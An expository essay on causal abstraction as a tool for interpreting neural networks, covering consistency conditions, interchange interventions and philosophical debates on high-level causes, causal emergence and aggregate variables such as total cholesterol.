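# High-level causal descriptions of low-level systems as a route to interpretable and robust AI

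## What a high-level causal description is and what is claimed for it

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the variables that directly cause it. Most systems have more than one such model. A litre of gas holds about 10²² molecules, and a physicist could in principle write a rule for the motion of each one. Physicists use temperature and pressure instead. According to Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, they do so because nobody can measure all the molecules and because a model of 10²² particles is a poor tool for someone who only wants to reason about temperature and pressure.

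The low-level model describes the system in detail, and the high-level model is a coarser one proposed to explain it. Researchers can describe a neural network with both. Its low-level model has a variable for every neuron, and the rules are long sums and products of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A high-level model of the same network might have four variables with names like "sum of the first two inputs". Causal abstraction is the relation that holds between the two models when their predictions agree about the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to the system.

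### The claim and its three parts

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call this kind of abstraction "arguably fundamental" to scientific practice, to causal inference, and to robust, efficient and interpretable AI. They describe three uses for it. Scientists often have hypotheses at one level, such as climate patterns or brain regions, and collect data at another. AI researchers want to relate an opaque network to a model people can understand, and Lorenz and Tull think a proven abstraction relation could be a gold standard for this. Some researchers also want to build systems that learn the right causal variables from raw data, which is called causal representation learning.

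The part of the claim about AI bundles together three things that need different evidence.

Explaining a system requires experiments inside it. If, according to the high-level model, a network stores a sum at some location, someone has to change the stored value and check whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts.

Robustness means performing well under changed conditions, so evidence for it has to come from the system's behavior on out-of-distribution inputs (inputs that differ systematically from those it was trained or tested on) or from a proof about them. A good explanation does not provide this evidence by itself. If a network is badly trained, an accurate high-level model of it describes a bad algorithm, and the network will keep failing in the ways the model predicts.

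Efficiency is the vaguest of the three. Lorenz and Tull connect it with generalisation, because a system that has learned the right causal variables should be able to apply what it has learned in new settings. Whether a high-level model takes less compute to run than the system it describes, or reduces the effort of studying that system, is a separate question that only a comparison of the resources needed at equal accuracy can settle.

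*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the first two parts by pointing out that people want to understand what a system will do on untried inputs, as well as the behaviour they have already observed. If a network solves a task with a general algorithm, that "might lend some confidence" that it will handle new instances. The hedge is right, because the network also has to recognise that the algorithm applies to the new input.

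### Interventions and what-if questions

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its normal causes. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a room that has two light bulbs and a window. The room is light if either bulb is on or if daylight comes in. Removing the first bulb is an intervention that replaces the rule for that bulb with the constant "off" and leaves every other rule unchanged. The second bulb or the window may still light the room. Their model also lists which interventions are possible. In this room nobody can reach the switch and there are no curtains, so the only options are removing either bulb, removing both, or doing nothing.

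Intervening on a variable can show whether it causes an outcome or only predicts it. A barometer predicts the weather, but moving its needle by hand does not change the weather. A model built only from observed correlations can fail to distinguish causes from predictors.

In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward built an account of explanation on this idea. As Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise the interventionist view, explaining something means finding what makes a difference to it, answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and showing how one could in principle control it. Temperature explains the pressure in a sealed container because heating the gas would raise the pressure.

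In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to explain a system that processes information: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. High-level causal models of neural networks belong to the middle level, the algorithm.

Researchers who study weather, brains or economies struggle to measure the small parts and can rarely change them one at a time. In a neural network they can read every value and overwrite any of them exactly, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) stress in *Causal Abstraction*. In one sense, then, the low-level causal facts are already available, because anyone with the weights can answer any what-if question about a single neuron by running the network again. But several billion correct statements about weights do not answer the questions people actually have, just as a film of every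 molecule in a boiler would not show an engineer when it will burst. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab lists some of these questions: whether the model is robust to a certain kind of input, whether it treats all groups fairly, and whether it is safe to deploy.

### The consistency condition

The formal theory uses an equation to state that the low-level model L and the high-level model H agree about interventions.

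- i is an intervention on L.
- Run(L with i) is the complete set of values that the variables of L take once i is in place and all the rules have done their work. Run(H with …) is the same thing for H.
- τ (tau) is the abstraction map. It translates a state of L into values for the variables of H.
- ω (omega) is the intervention map. It assigns to a low-level intervention the high-level intervention that counts as its counterpart.

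H is then consistent with L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

The left side is the result of intervening on the detailed system, letting it run, and then translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then running the short model. Causal abstraction requires the two results to be equal. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the condition for probabilistic models, and they compare probability distributions where this version compares values. They also place two requirements on ω. Every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level counterpart, so that the short model includes only changes that someone could make. And if one low-level intervention extends another (removing both bulbs extends removing one), their high-level counterparts must be in the same order.

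A committee of three illustrates the condition. Ann, Bob and Cem each vote yes (1) or no (0) on a motion. L has four variables: the three votes and the outcome. H has two: the number of yes votes and the outcome. The map τ adds up the votes and leaves the outcome unchanged. The map ω turns "set the votes to 1, 1, 0" into "set the count to 2", and likewise for the other seven ways of fixing all three votes.

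In the first case, the majority decides. Fixing the votes at 1, 1, 0 makes the motion pass, and τ maps this outcome to "count 2, passed". Setting the count to 2 in H, whose rule is "pass if the count is at least 2", gives the same result. The two results match for all eight settings of the votes.

Now give Ann a veto, so that a motion needs a majority that includes her.

| Yes votes | Votes of Ann, Bob, Cem | Majority decides | Ann has a veto |
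|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | fails | fails |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | fails | fails |
| 2 | 110, 101 | passes | passes |
| 2 | 011 | passes | fails |
| 3 | 111 | passes | passes |

With two yes votes, the outcome depends on who cast them. H is 2 in all three settings, so its rule must assign them the same outcome, and at least one setting breaks the equation. No other rule for H can fix this, because the count doesn't record who voted yes. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) warn generally against merging X, Y and Z into X + Y + Z if settings with equal sums lead to different outcomes.

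A different high-level model does satisfy the condition for this committee. It keeps Ann's vote as one variable and uses a second to count the yes votes of Bob and Cem. The motion passes if Ann votes yes and the count is at least 1. This model has six combinations of values, compared with eight in L. The plain count has only four values but fails the condition, so how far a system can be simplified depends on how it works.

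The example also shows why the domain of ω matters. If someone fixes only Ann's vote at yes and lets the others vote as they normally would, the count could be 1, 2 or 3, so the intervention doesn't correspond to a single value of the count. Beckers and Halpern describe the same problem in a larger election, with 99 voters in three groups and a campaign that can run two advertisements. A model that tracks only the group totals is consistent with the detailed one as long as the interventions concern the advertisements, but setting the third voter's vote directly has no clear counterpart among the totals. The committee's count is therefore an abstraction relative to interventions that fix all three votes, and a claim of causal abstraction is incomplete without a list of the interventions it covers.

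### Interchange interventions and a graded measure of fit

Testing the condition on a network requires changing its internal values in meaningful ways. Setting a neuron to an arbitrary number may put the network in a state that no input produces, so researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the base, and replace an internal value with the value it takes on another input, the source.

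The Stanford post uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. On the base input 1, 3, 5, the high-level model stores 4 and returns 9. On the source input 4, 5, 6, it stores 9 and returns 15. If the stored 9 replaces the 4 in the base run, the high-level model adds the base's third number, 5, and returns 14. To test whether a certain group of neurons holds the stored sum, the experimenter copies the activity of those neurons from the source run into the base run. An output of 14 is some evidence for the hypothesis, while an output of 9 suggests that these neurons do not carry the sum, at least not in a way the rest of the network relies on.

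Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network outputs what the high-level model predicts. If the base and source inputs are always the same, the swaps have no effect, and IIA only measures how often the network and the high-level model give the same output for the same input. IIA is a stricter test when the inputs differ, and a network that gives the correct output for every input can still have imperfect IIA.

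A small network from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows how a high-level model can match a network on every input but fail under some interventions. The network finds the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. Its three middle neurons compute a − b and b − a, each replaced by zero if negative, and a + b. The output is half the sum of the three, which always equals the larger number. The high-level model has one middle variable, a flag for whether a is at least as large as b, and returns a if the flag is yes and b if it is no. The paper presents this model as the result of ignoring the third neuron, merging the other two, and then merging their values into yes and no. The flag model matches the network on every input. But suppose the base input is 2, 3 and the first two neurons are set to the values they have on the source input 5, 1, which are 4 and 0. The network then returns half of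 4 + 0 + 5, or 4.5, while the flag model, with its flag set to yes by the same source input, returns 2. The outputs differ because the first two neurons encode how far apart the numbers are, while the flag encodes only which is larger. The flag model is therefore an abstraction of this network for interventions on the inputs, but not for interventions on the middle neurons. Replacing the flag with the size of the difference makes the model match under those interventions too.

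IIA gives partial credit, which is useful but a little risky. Take the committee with Ann's veto, and suppose the high-level model passes every motion with at least two yes votes. The model is wrong about one setting in eight, so it agrees with the committee 87.5% of the time if all settings are equally common. If Bob and Cem hardly ever outvote Ann, the figure approaches 100% even though the model still leaves out the veto, because the average depends on which interventions the experimenter samples. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Halpern and Frederick Eberhardt, offers a stricter measure, the largest discrepancy over all the interventions considered, which counts the veto in full however rarely Ann uses it. The worst case is often what matters when deciding whether a system is safe to deploy, and IIA does not measure it.

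Real networks seldom represent a concept in a distinct group of neurons. Researchers therefore often re-express the activations in new coordinates using an alignment map, which a method such as distributed alignment search (DAS) learns from data. The main objection to the approach is that, without limits on the choice of map, nearly any network can match nearly any algorithm for its task.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

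All this machinery exists to keep people from mistaking a convincing explanation for an accurate one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two virtues of an explanation that researchers had often confused: plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produces the behaviour. They worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

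Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can help people without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the system reached its answer. They illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

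The same confusion has since arisen with language models that explain their own answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours explanations that sound right, and gives the example of a doctor who accepts such an explanation without checking it and treats the patient wrongly.

Interchange interventions meet the demand to keep human taste out of the test, because the network's output determines whether a prediction was correct. They also test more than whether two models give the same answers. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg don't defend this assumption, and the network that finds the larger number and its flag model are a counterexample, because they give the same answers but work differently.

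Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the system loses information, so somebody can always find an input where the two differ, and collecting such counterexamples teaches little. They asked for measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. IIA is one attempt at such a measure. It measures how well a high-level model fits a network under a chosen alignment, but researchers still disagree about whether a high score amounts to faithfulness.

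### Where the theory came from

The idea of merging many small variables into a few large ones goes back at least to Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon in 1994. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) gave it an early precise form for images. The paper groups together all images that have the same effect on some behaviour when an experimenter shows them, and treats each group as one value of a new, larger variable. In its test case, a horizontal bar in the image influences the behaviour, while a vertical bar only accompanies it because a hidden factor produces both. Both bars help predict the behaviour, but adding a vertical bar to the image does not change it. Rubenstein and colleagues followed in 2017 with the general condition that uses τ and ω. Beckers and Halpern found this condition too permissive, partly because a freely chosen ω can hide real differences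 between two models. They proposed a series of stricter definitions in which τ determines ω. In the strictest, each high-level variable has its own separate cluster of low-level variables, as the committee's count has the three votes. From 2020, Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied the theory to neural networks, and their 2025 paper uses it as a common language for a wide range of methods for studying the inner workings of AI models. Lorenz and Tull have since restated many of the competing definitions in category theory, the mathematics of structure and composition, partly because researchers still do not agree on which definition suits which situation.

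## A peg, a pigeon and a four-state system: whether a coarser cause can explain better

The consistency condition determines whether a coarse causal model agrees with a detailed one. It leaves open whether the coarse model is a better explanation or just a convenient summary. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly with toy examples, and some scientists have more recently tried to settle it by measurement.

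### Putnam's peg

Hilary Putnam's example is a wooden board with two holes. In the version that Sober (1999) discusses in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, one hole is a circle 1 inch across and the other is a square 1 inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. The peg's side is shorter than the side of the square hole, while the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, which is too long for the round hole. If the peg and the board are rigid, this geometry fully explains the result.

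A physicist could in principle start from the position of every particle in the wood and derive the same result. Putnam denied that this derivation would explain it. In a 1973 version of the argument, which Lugg (1974) criticises in *Putnam on Reductionism*, Putnam wrote that being able to deduce a system's behaviour from its particles does not mean being able to explain it from them. An explanation has to bring out the relevant features, and the particle-level description obscures them. His broader aim was to counter the fear that science will one day debunk our mental lives by explaining behaviour mechanically. Putnam's *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) replies that the autonomy of the mind has nothing to do with what we are made of, just as the peg's fit has little to do with its material.

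Putnam thought the geometric explanation was objectively better than the particle one because it is more general, and he quoted Alan Garfinkel's remark that "a good explanation is invariant under small perturbations of the assumptions". If a few thousand molecules shifted, the geometric explanation would still apply, but the particle derivation would have to be redone. Putnam did not much care whether people called the particle account a "terrible" explanation or no explanation at all.

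Sober replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. Saying the peg fits because it is green would be a mistake, since its colour has no effect on the outcome, but its particles do have an effect. Putnam's defenders might point out that the peg would still have gone through the same hole if it had the same dimensions but different particles. But a fair comparison would also require changing the dimensions while leaving every particle where it is, which is impossible.

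For Sober, the choice between the two explanations is a matter of taste. If two pegs are made of different materials, geometry gives one explanation for both, while particle physics gives a separate explanation for each, and he thinks science has room for people who prefer either. He also gives an example where the detail is clearly useful. Suppose all cigarette smoke contains one of two carcinogens, and one is more dangerous than the other. The probability of cancer given smoking is then an average of two probabilities, weighted by how common each carcinogen is. If the risks were 30% and 10% and the carcinogens were equally common, "smoking" would carry a risk of 20%, although no individual smoker would have that risk. The two carcinogens might also cause different tumours that need different treatments.

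Sober is right that the particle-level description explains something. But every arrangement of particles that makes a rigid cube of the right size gives the same result, while the smoker's two kinds of smoke give different results. This difference between the peg and the smoker is not a matter of taste, and an account of good coarse explanations has to capture it.

### Yablo's pigeon

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. Someone shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. It sounds true to say that she pecked because the target was red, and also that she pecked because it was scarlet, but "red" seems the better explanation. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) calls "scarlet" overly specific, because it leaves out that Sophie would have pecked at other reds too.

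Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect if it contains just enough to produce it. His precise definition has two conditions. For a property C to be proportional to an effect E:

- If any more general version of C had been present without C, E would not have happened.
- If C had been present without any given more specific version of it, E would still have happened.

Scarlet fails the first condition because red is more general, and a red target that was not scarlet would still have made Sophie peck. Red meets both conditions. "The target was coloured" is too general and fails the second condition, because Sophie ignores blue targets.

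Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, accepts that "red" is the better answer but insists that "scarlet" is also true. Replacing the scarlet target with a blue one would stop the pecking, so the scarlet colour makes a difference. In his view, a causal claim can go wrong by asserting a dependence that does not exist or by leaving out one that does, and the "scarlet" claim makes only the second mistake. Claims can leave out more or less, so proportionality comes in degrees.

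Proportionality is harder to define than the pigeon example suggests. In 2010 Woodward required a causal claim to convey accurate information about when the effect occurs, and nothing more. Laura Franklin-Hall found a counterexample, a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable passes the test even though it leaves out every other colour. Lawrence Shapiro and Sober raised a different problem. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. "X is 3" is then more specific than the effect requires, but it would be absurd to deny that X being 3 can cause Y to be 6.

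Woodward's revised rule is that, among the explanations of an effect that people can actually produce, they should prefer the one that most fully represents what the effect depends on, other things being equal. This handles both counterexamples but weakens the case for coarse causes. A list of every shade on the colour chart, with "peck" or "no peck" next to each, is clumsy, but it contains all the information about Sophie's behaviour that "red" does. The rule therefore allows the coarse variable but does not require it.

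Franklin-Hall also worried that proportionality would favor absurdly broad causes. If tickling Sophie's chin or stimulating her brain also makes her peck, the preferred cause might be "a red target or tickling or stimulation". Woodward answers that an experimenter can set these separately, and that a blindfold would block the effect of the target but not the effect of the tickling. The merged variable cannot represent such an experiment. Whether merging is acceptable depends on which interventions the model has to cover, as with the committee whose votes a model adds up.

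### When the details stop mattering

What separates the peg from the smoker is, in Woodward's terms, conditional irrelevance. Let X be the high-level variables, Y the low-level ones and E the effect to be explained. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if three things are true:

1. Some interventions on X change E.
2. Some interventions on Y change E.
3. Once an intervention has fixed X, no further change to Y that is compatible with that value of X changes E.

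The shade of red is irrelevant to Sophie's pecking in this sense. Individual votes are also irrelevant to a committee's majority decision once the count is fixed, but Ann's vote matters if she has a veto. Woodward notes that his condition is stronger than multiple realizability, which only requires that different physical states can amount to the same high-level state. Smoking, for example, is multiply realizable because it can involve either carcinogen, but which one it involves still affects the risk.

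Perfect cases are rare. The macroscopic behaviour of a gas depends on its temperature, pressure and volume for almost all arrangements of the molecules, but a few unusual arrangements behave differently. Woodward borrows another example from the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, in which a simple computer model can reproduce realistic fluid flow while leaving out most of what the fluid's particles do. If such details always mattered, they wrote, anyone modelling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks, a possibility they called "model chaos".

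Low-level details sometimes still matter a little. Woodward thinks that facts about neurons probably help explain some behaviour even after the psychological facts are fixed. An explanation that mixes the two levels would then be better than a purely psychological one. *Autonomy Generalised* defines autonomy so that a high-level description can be independent of some low-level details but not others. It also extends the idea from causes to laws and to the way systems change over time.

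Franklin-Hall objects that, by the interventionist standard, high-level explanations are always poorer because they represent fewer of the features that the outcome depends on. Woodward answers that the outcome usually does not depend on the missing features once the high-level values are fixed. He adds that an explanation has to be something somebody can produce. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said he did not understand why superconductivity occurs, although he had helped create the theory that governs the electrons involved. An explanation may have been implicit in that theory, but nobody had one until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer showed what superconductivity depends on.

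The philosopher Brad Weslake wants a stronger defence of high-level explanations that would hold even for someone with unlimited knowledge and computing power. He argues that the gas law explains more deeply than quantum mechanics because it would also hold in worlds with different physics, such as a Newtonian one. Woodward objects that the law would also hold in a world where little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, and he finds it hard to see how that makes it a better explanation of gases in our world.

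Woodward concludes only that when the details are conditionally irrelevant, the high-level explanation is no worse than the low-level one, even for someone who could give both. Human limits are one reason to use the high-level explanation, but they can't make it adequate, because being too busy to measure a detail such as the carcinogen doesn't make it irrelevant.

Geiger and colleagues cite Putnam among many who argued that researchers with unlimited access to a brain would still be far from understanding thought. They regard artificial neural networks, whose internals are fully accessible, as a test bed for ideas about explanation.

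### Does the low-level cause leave anything to do?

A more radical objection is that high-level causes do not cause anything. Jaegwon Kim developed it as an argument about the mind. Suppose someone winces in pain. The pain depends on a brain state, which is enough to produce the wince through nerves and muscles. According to the exclusion principle, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* states it, an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. If the brain state is sufficient and the pain is distinct from it, the pain plays no part in causing the wince.

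The argument does not depend on anything specific to minds, so if it succeeds, it also casts doubt on whether the temperature of a gas, the shape of a peg or any high-level variable in a neural network can be a cause.

List and Menzies (2009), in *Nonreductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that the principle is sometimes false. They think of a cause as something that makes a difference, so that the effect would occur if the cause were present and would not occur if it were absent. The pain passes this test if the person would not have winced without it. The brain state may fail it, because if that exact pattern of neural activity had been absent, a slightly different one would probably have taken its place, and the person would still have been in pain and winced.

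On this account, whether the cause is a high-level or a low-level property depends on the system. List and Menzies argue that when the high-level relation holds however the physical details vary, it excludes the low-level cause, which reverses Kim's argument. When the relation depends on how the high-level property is realised, the low-level cause excludes the high-level one.

The reply has at least two weak points. The first is how it decides which alternative situations are close to the actual one. Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet, sees a scarlet patch and pecks. The patch is red, but List and Menzies do not want "red" to be the cause, so they have to count situations in which the patch is another shade of red as being as close as what really happened. David Lewis, whose theory of what-if statements they adapt, held that the actual situation is always closest to itself. *List and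 Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) objects that this change adds a free parameter that they do not explain. Adjusting what counts as close can change which level is identified as the cause.

The second weak point is the demand for proportionality. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that this demand is a flaw in such replies and that nobody should use it to defend high-level causes. Shapiro and Sober's example shows why one might agree. If X being 3 can cause Y to be 6 even though X being 22 would also have made Y 6, then the exact brain state can cause the wince even though another state would also have caused it. Kim's defenders can also say that causes produce their effects, and that a replaceable brain state can still produce the wince.

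Woodward avoids most of this because he doesn't think that a true high-level causal claim makes the low-level one false. The pain and the brain state can both make a difference to the wince, just as "red" and "scarlet" are both true of Sophie. He gives up the idea that high-level causes displace low-level ones, but they don't need to do that to explain an effect.

### Causal emergence on four states

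The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks that high-level causes can explain a system better than low-level ones, and that the difference can be measured. *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2016) argues that a coarse model can be more informative about a system's causes than a fully detailed description, and calls this causal emergence.

The measure is effective information (EI). Set the system to each of its possible states equally often, and record which state comes next. EI is the amount of information, in bits, that the chosen state gives about the next one:

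EI = H(next state) − H(next state, given the chosen state).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 bits when the outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin, and log₂ n bits for n equally likely outcomes. The first term is the uncertainty about the next state when the chosen state is unknown, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains when the chosen state is known. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the field, defines causal emergence as the EI of the coarse description minus the EI of the detailed one.

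A system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each. Once in state 4, it stays there.

When an experimenter chooses all four states equally often, all four are also equally likely to come next, so the first term is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After state 1, 2 or 3, three outcomes are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty. After state 4 there is none. The average is 3/4 × 1.585 ≈ 1.189 bits, and so

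EI = 2 − 1.189 ≈ 0.81 bits.

We can merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state, A, and call state 4 B. Each state then always leads to itself. When the experimenter chooses each half the time, the uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and knowing the chosen state removes all of it, so EI is 1 bit. This is about 0.19 bits higher than for the detailed description, although the coarse description leaves out which of the three merged states the system is in.

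The problem is that the experimenter ran two different experiments. The first started the system in state 4 a quarter of the time, but choosing A and B equally often starts it there half the time. We can repeat the second experiment on the detailed system by dividing A's half equally among its three states, which gives weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. The first term is then 3 × 1/6 × log₂ 6 + 1/2 × log₂ 2 ≈ 1.792 bits and the second is 1/2 × 1.585 ≈ 0.792 bits, so the difference is exactly 1 bit.

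Conversely, if the experimenter chooses A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, as in the first experiment, the merged system's EI falls to 0.81 bits.

| How often the system starts in states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Information, four states | Information, merged states |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions have the same figure within each row. Hoel compares the four-state figure from the first row with the merged figure from the second, so the whole gain comes from the change of weights.

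In any system, merging states can never increase the information between a chosen state and the next one if the weights stay the same. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. In the four-state system, merging loses no information because states 1, 2 and 3 have the same effects, which is another instance of Woodward's conditional irrelevance.

The weights also depend on how finely someone describes the system. Suppose a closer look reveals that state 4 is really three states, among which the system moves at random. There are now six states in two groups of three. Choosing all six equally often gives an EI of log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit, up from 0.81, so merging the states into A and B no longer increases it. It would be strange if the causal power of A and B depended on the level of detail in the description.

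Hoel grounds causal emergence in channel capacity, which Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s. A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry when the sender uses its inputs in the best proportions. This explains the numbers for the four-state system. Its capacity is 1 bit, but equal weights on the four states use only 0.81 bits, and merging the states amounts to a better choice of weights. However, the 1 bit is the capacity of the detailed system, and a coarse description can never exceed it.

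Several critics have reached similar conclusions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed Hoel's theory in a 2017 blog post titled *Higher-Level Causation Exists (But I Wish It Didn't)*. Joe Dewhurst argued in 2021 that effective information supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, concerning what we can learn about a system. In *Causal Emergence: When Distortions in a Map Obscure the Territory* (2022), Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee trace the problem to Hoel's averaging and to a distribution over states that is not part of the system. They also object that interventions on Hoel's merged variables can be ambiguous, because "set the system to A" does not specify which of the three states to put it in. This ambiguity is harmless when all three states behave alike, but misleading when they differ, as the two carcinogens do.

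The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) cites work by Renzo Comolatti and Hoel that finds causal emergence under many different measures of causation, so supporters can point out that the effect is not confined to one formula. This support is weaker than it sounds, because a measure that averages over possible causes also needs weights and can inherit the same problem.

Researchers have also applied the theory to data. *Emergence* describes a study in which Brennan Klein and colleagues analysed protein interaction networks from more than 1,800 species, with over eight million interactions. Multicellular organisms generally showed more causal emergence than single-celled ones. This may well be a real difference in how the networks are organised, and biologists can investigate it without assuming that the larger scale has causal powers of its own.

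Hoel has since revised the theory. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) drops the idea that a system has one privileged scale. It divides a system's causal workings among all the scales that contribute to them, and calls a system more complex when more scales contribute. It also starts from a notion of causation meant to hold under different background assumptions, which is the right requirement given the problem with weights. But the data-processing inequality applies to any reformulation. If a measure still ranks A and B above the four states when the weights match, the higher score must come from something other than information about what happens next, such as less noise or fewer states.

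Those are good things to reward in an explanation. Suppose someone wants to know why the system has never reached state 4. The merged description makes the reason obvious, since the system started in A and A never leads to B. The full table of sixteen transition probabilities contains the same answer, but the reader has to notice that three of its rows are identical and that none leads to state 4. With four states this takes a moment, and with 10²² molecules nobody could do it. A coarser description can therefore explain better because it shows which differences matter, but it doesn't add any causal power to the system. How much better it explains depends on the question. The merged description is useless for finding out how often the system visits state 2, and Putnam's geometry doesn't help when a peg has swollen in the rain.

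## Total cholesterol and El Niño: which aggregates have a definite effect

Doctors long treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Rubenstein and colleagues recount that when researchers tested this by putting patients on diets that raised or lowered the total, higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease in some experiments and less in others. The total combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), two kinds of particle that carry cholesterol in the blood. LDL is usually thought to promote heart disease and HDL to protect against it, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects.

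Suppose each extra unit of LDL raises a patient's risk of heart disease by 0.2 percentage points, and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by 0.1. These coefficients are invented to illustrate the problem.

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | 0 | +20 | +4 points |
| +10 | +10 | +20 | +1 point |
| 0 | +20 | +20 | −2 points |
| −20 | +40 | +20 | −8 points |

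"Raise total cholesterol by 20" therefore has no single effect. The abstraction map adds LDL and HDL, so all four rows translate into the same high-level intervention. A model that contains only the total must predict the same effect for all of them, so the consistency condition fails. The flag model of the network that finds the larger of two numbers failed for the same reason.

HDL's benefit is now in doubt, because several drugs that raise it have failed to prevent heart attacks in large trials. The argument would still hold if HDL had no effect, because the first row would still add 4 points and the third row would add none.

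### Ambiguous interventions

Spirtes and Scheines (2004) brought the total cholesterol example into this literature in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. They call an intervention ambiguous when setting a variable doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that have the causal effect. In their hypothetical population, LDL and HDL are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The risk of heart disease is then 10% if HDL is the high one and 80% if LDL is. The average risk in this population works out to about 48%, so setting the total to medium could help or harm a patient. The observed risk among people with a medium total is about 61%, which neither way of setting the total to medium would produce.

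Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to state the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium: reporting both figures, averaging them using prior probabilities for LDL and HDL, or saying "can't tell". They object only to reporting one of the figures as if it were the whole answer, and they point out that a randomised trial would do this. Randomisation protects a trial against hidden differences between the patients in its two arms, but it doesn't help here, because the trial tests only one way of changing the total and its data can't show that another way would have worked differently.

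Whether an aggregate has a definite effect can depend on the outcome. In a variant of the cholesterol example, disease risk is 10%, 30% or 80% for a low, medium or high total, whichever particle is responsible. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect, because setting it to medium always gives a 30% risk. It still has no definite effect on another disease in the example, which only HDL causes.

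The variant depends on two different mixtures of particles happening to carry exactly the same risk. Methods for inferring causes from data commonly assume that such coincidences do not happen, and Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption to allow aggregates like this one.

### Grouping states by their effects

Causal feature learning approaches the problem from the other end. Instead of choosing an aggregate and then checking it for ambiguity, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, build the aggregate out of states that have the same effect. Two low-level states x₁ and x₂ go into one group if and only if, for every outcome y,

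P(y | set x to x₁) = P(y | set x to x₂).

They also group two outcomes together if one is as likely as the other whatever state an experimenter sets. The groups of states are the values of a high-level cause, and the groups of outcomes are the values of a high-level effect. This is the coarsest description that keeps all the information about the effects of interventions.

In the first cholesterol population, the rule merges none of the four combinations of LDL and HDL, because each has a different risk (40%, 10%, 80% and 30%). In the variant, it merges the two mixed combinations, which produces total cholesterol without anyone having to specify it in advance.

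Chalupka and colleagues tried the method on a simulated experiment with 10,000 images and 100 neurons. A horizontal bar in the image made half the neurons fire a joint pulse 80% of the time, and a vertical bar made the same neurons fire in a rhythm 80% of the time. The other neurons sometimes fired in a separate rhythm, regardless of the image. The algorithm estimated how likely each response was after each image, grouped the images with similar effects and the responses with similar causes, and merged any groups that still looked alike. It recovered the four kinds of image (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both or neither) and the four matching kinds of response. It also ignored the unrelated rhythm, whereas sorting the recordings by appearance would have split each group of responses in two.

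The rule requires experiments, which researchers often can't run. A researcher with only observations can group states by the outcomes that accompany them, but a hidden common cause may then separate states that have the same effect. By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, these observational groups may be too fine, but they do not mix states with different effects, except in a vanishingly small set of cases. An experimenter can therefore test one state from each group and merge the groups that have the same effect, which takes far fewer experiments than testing every state.

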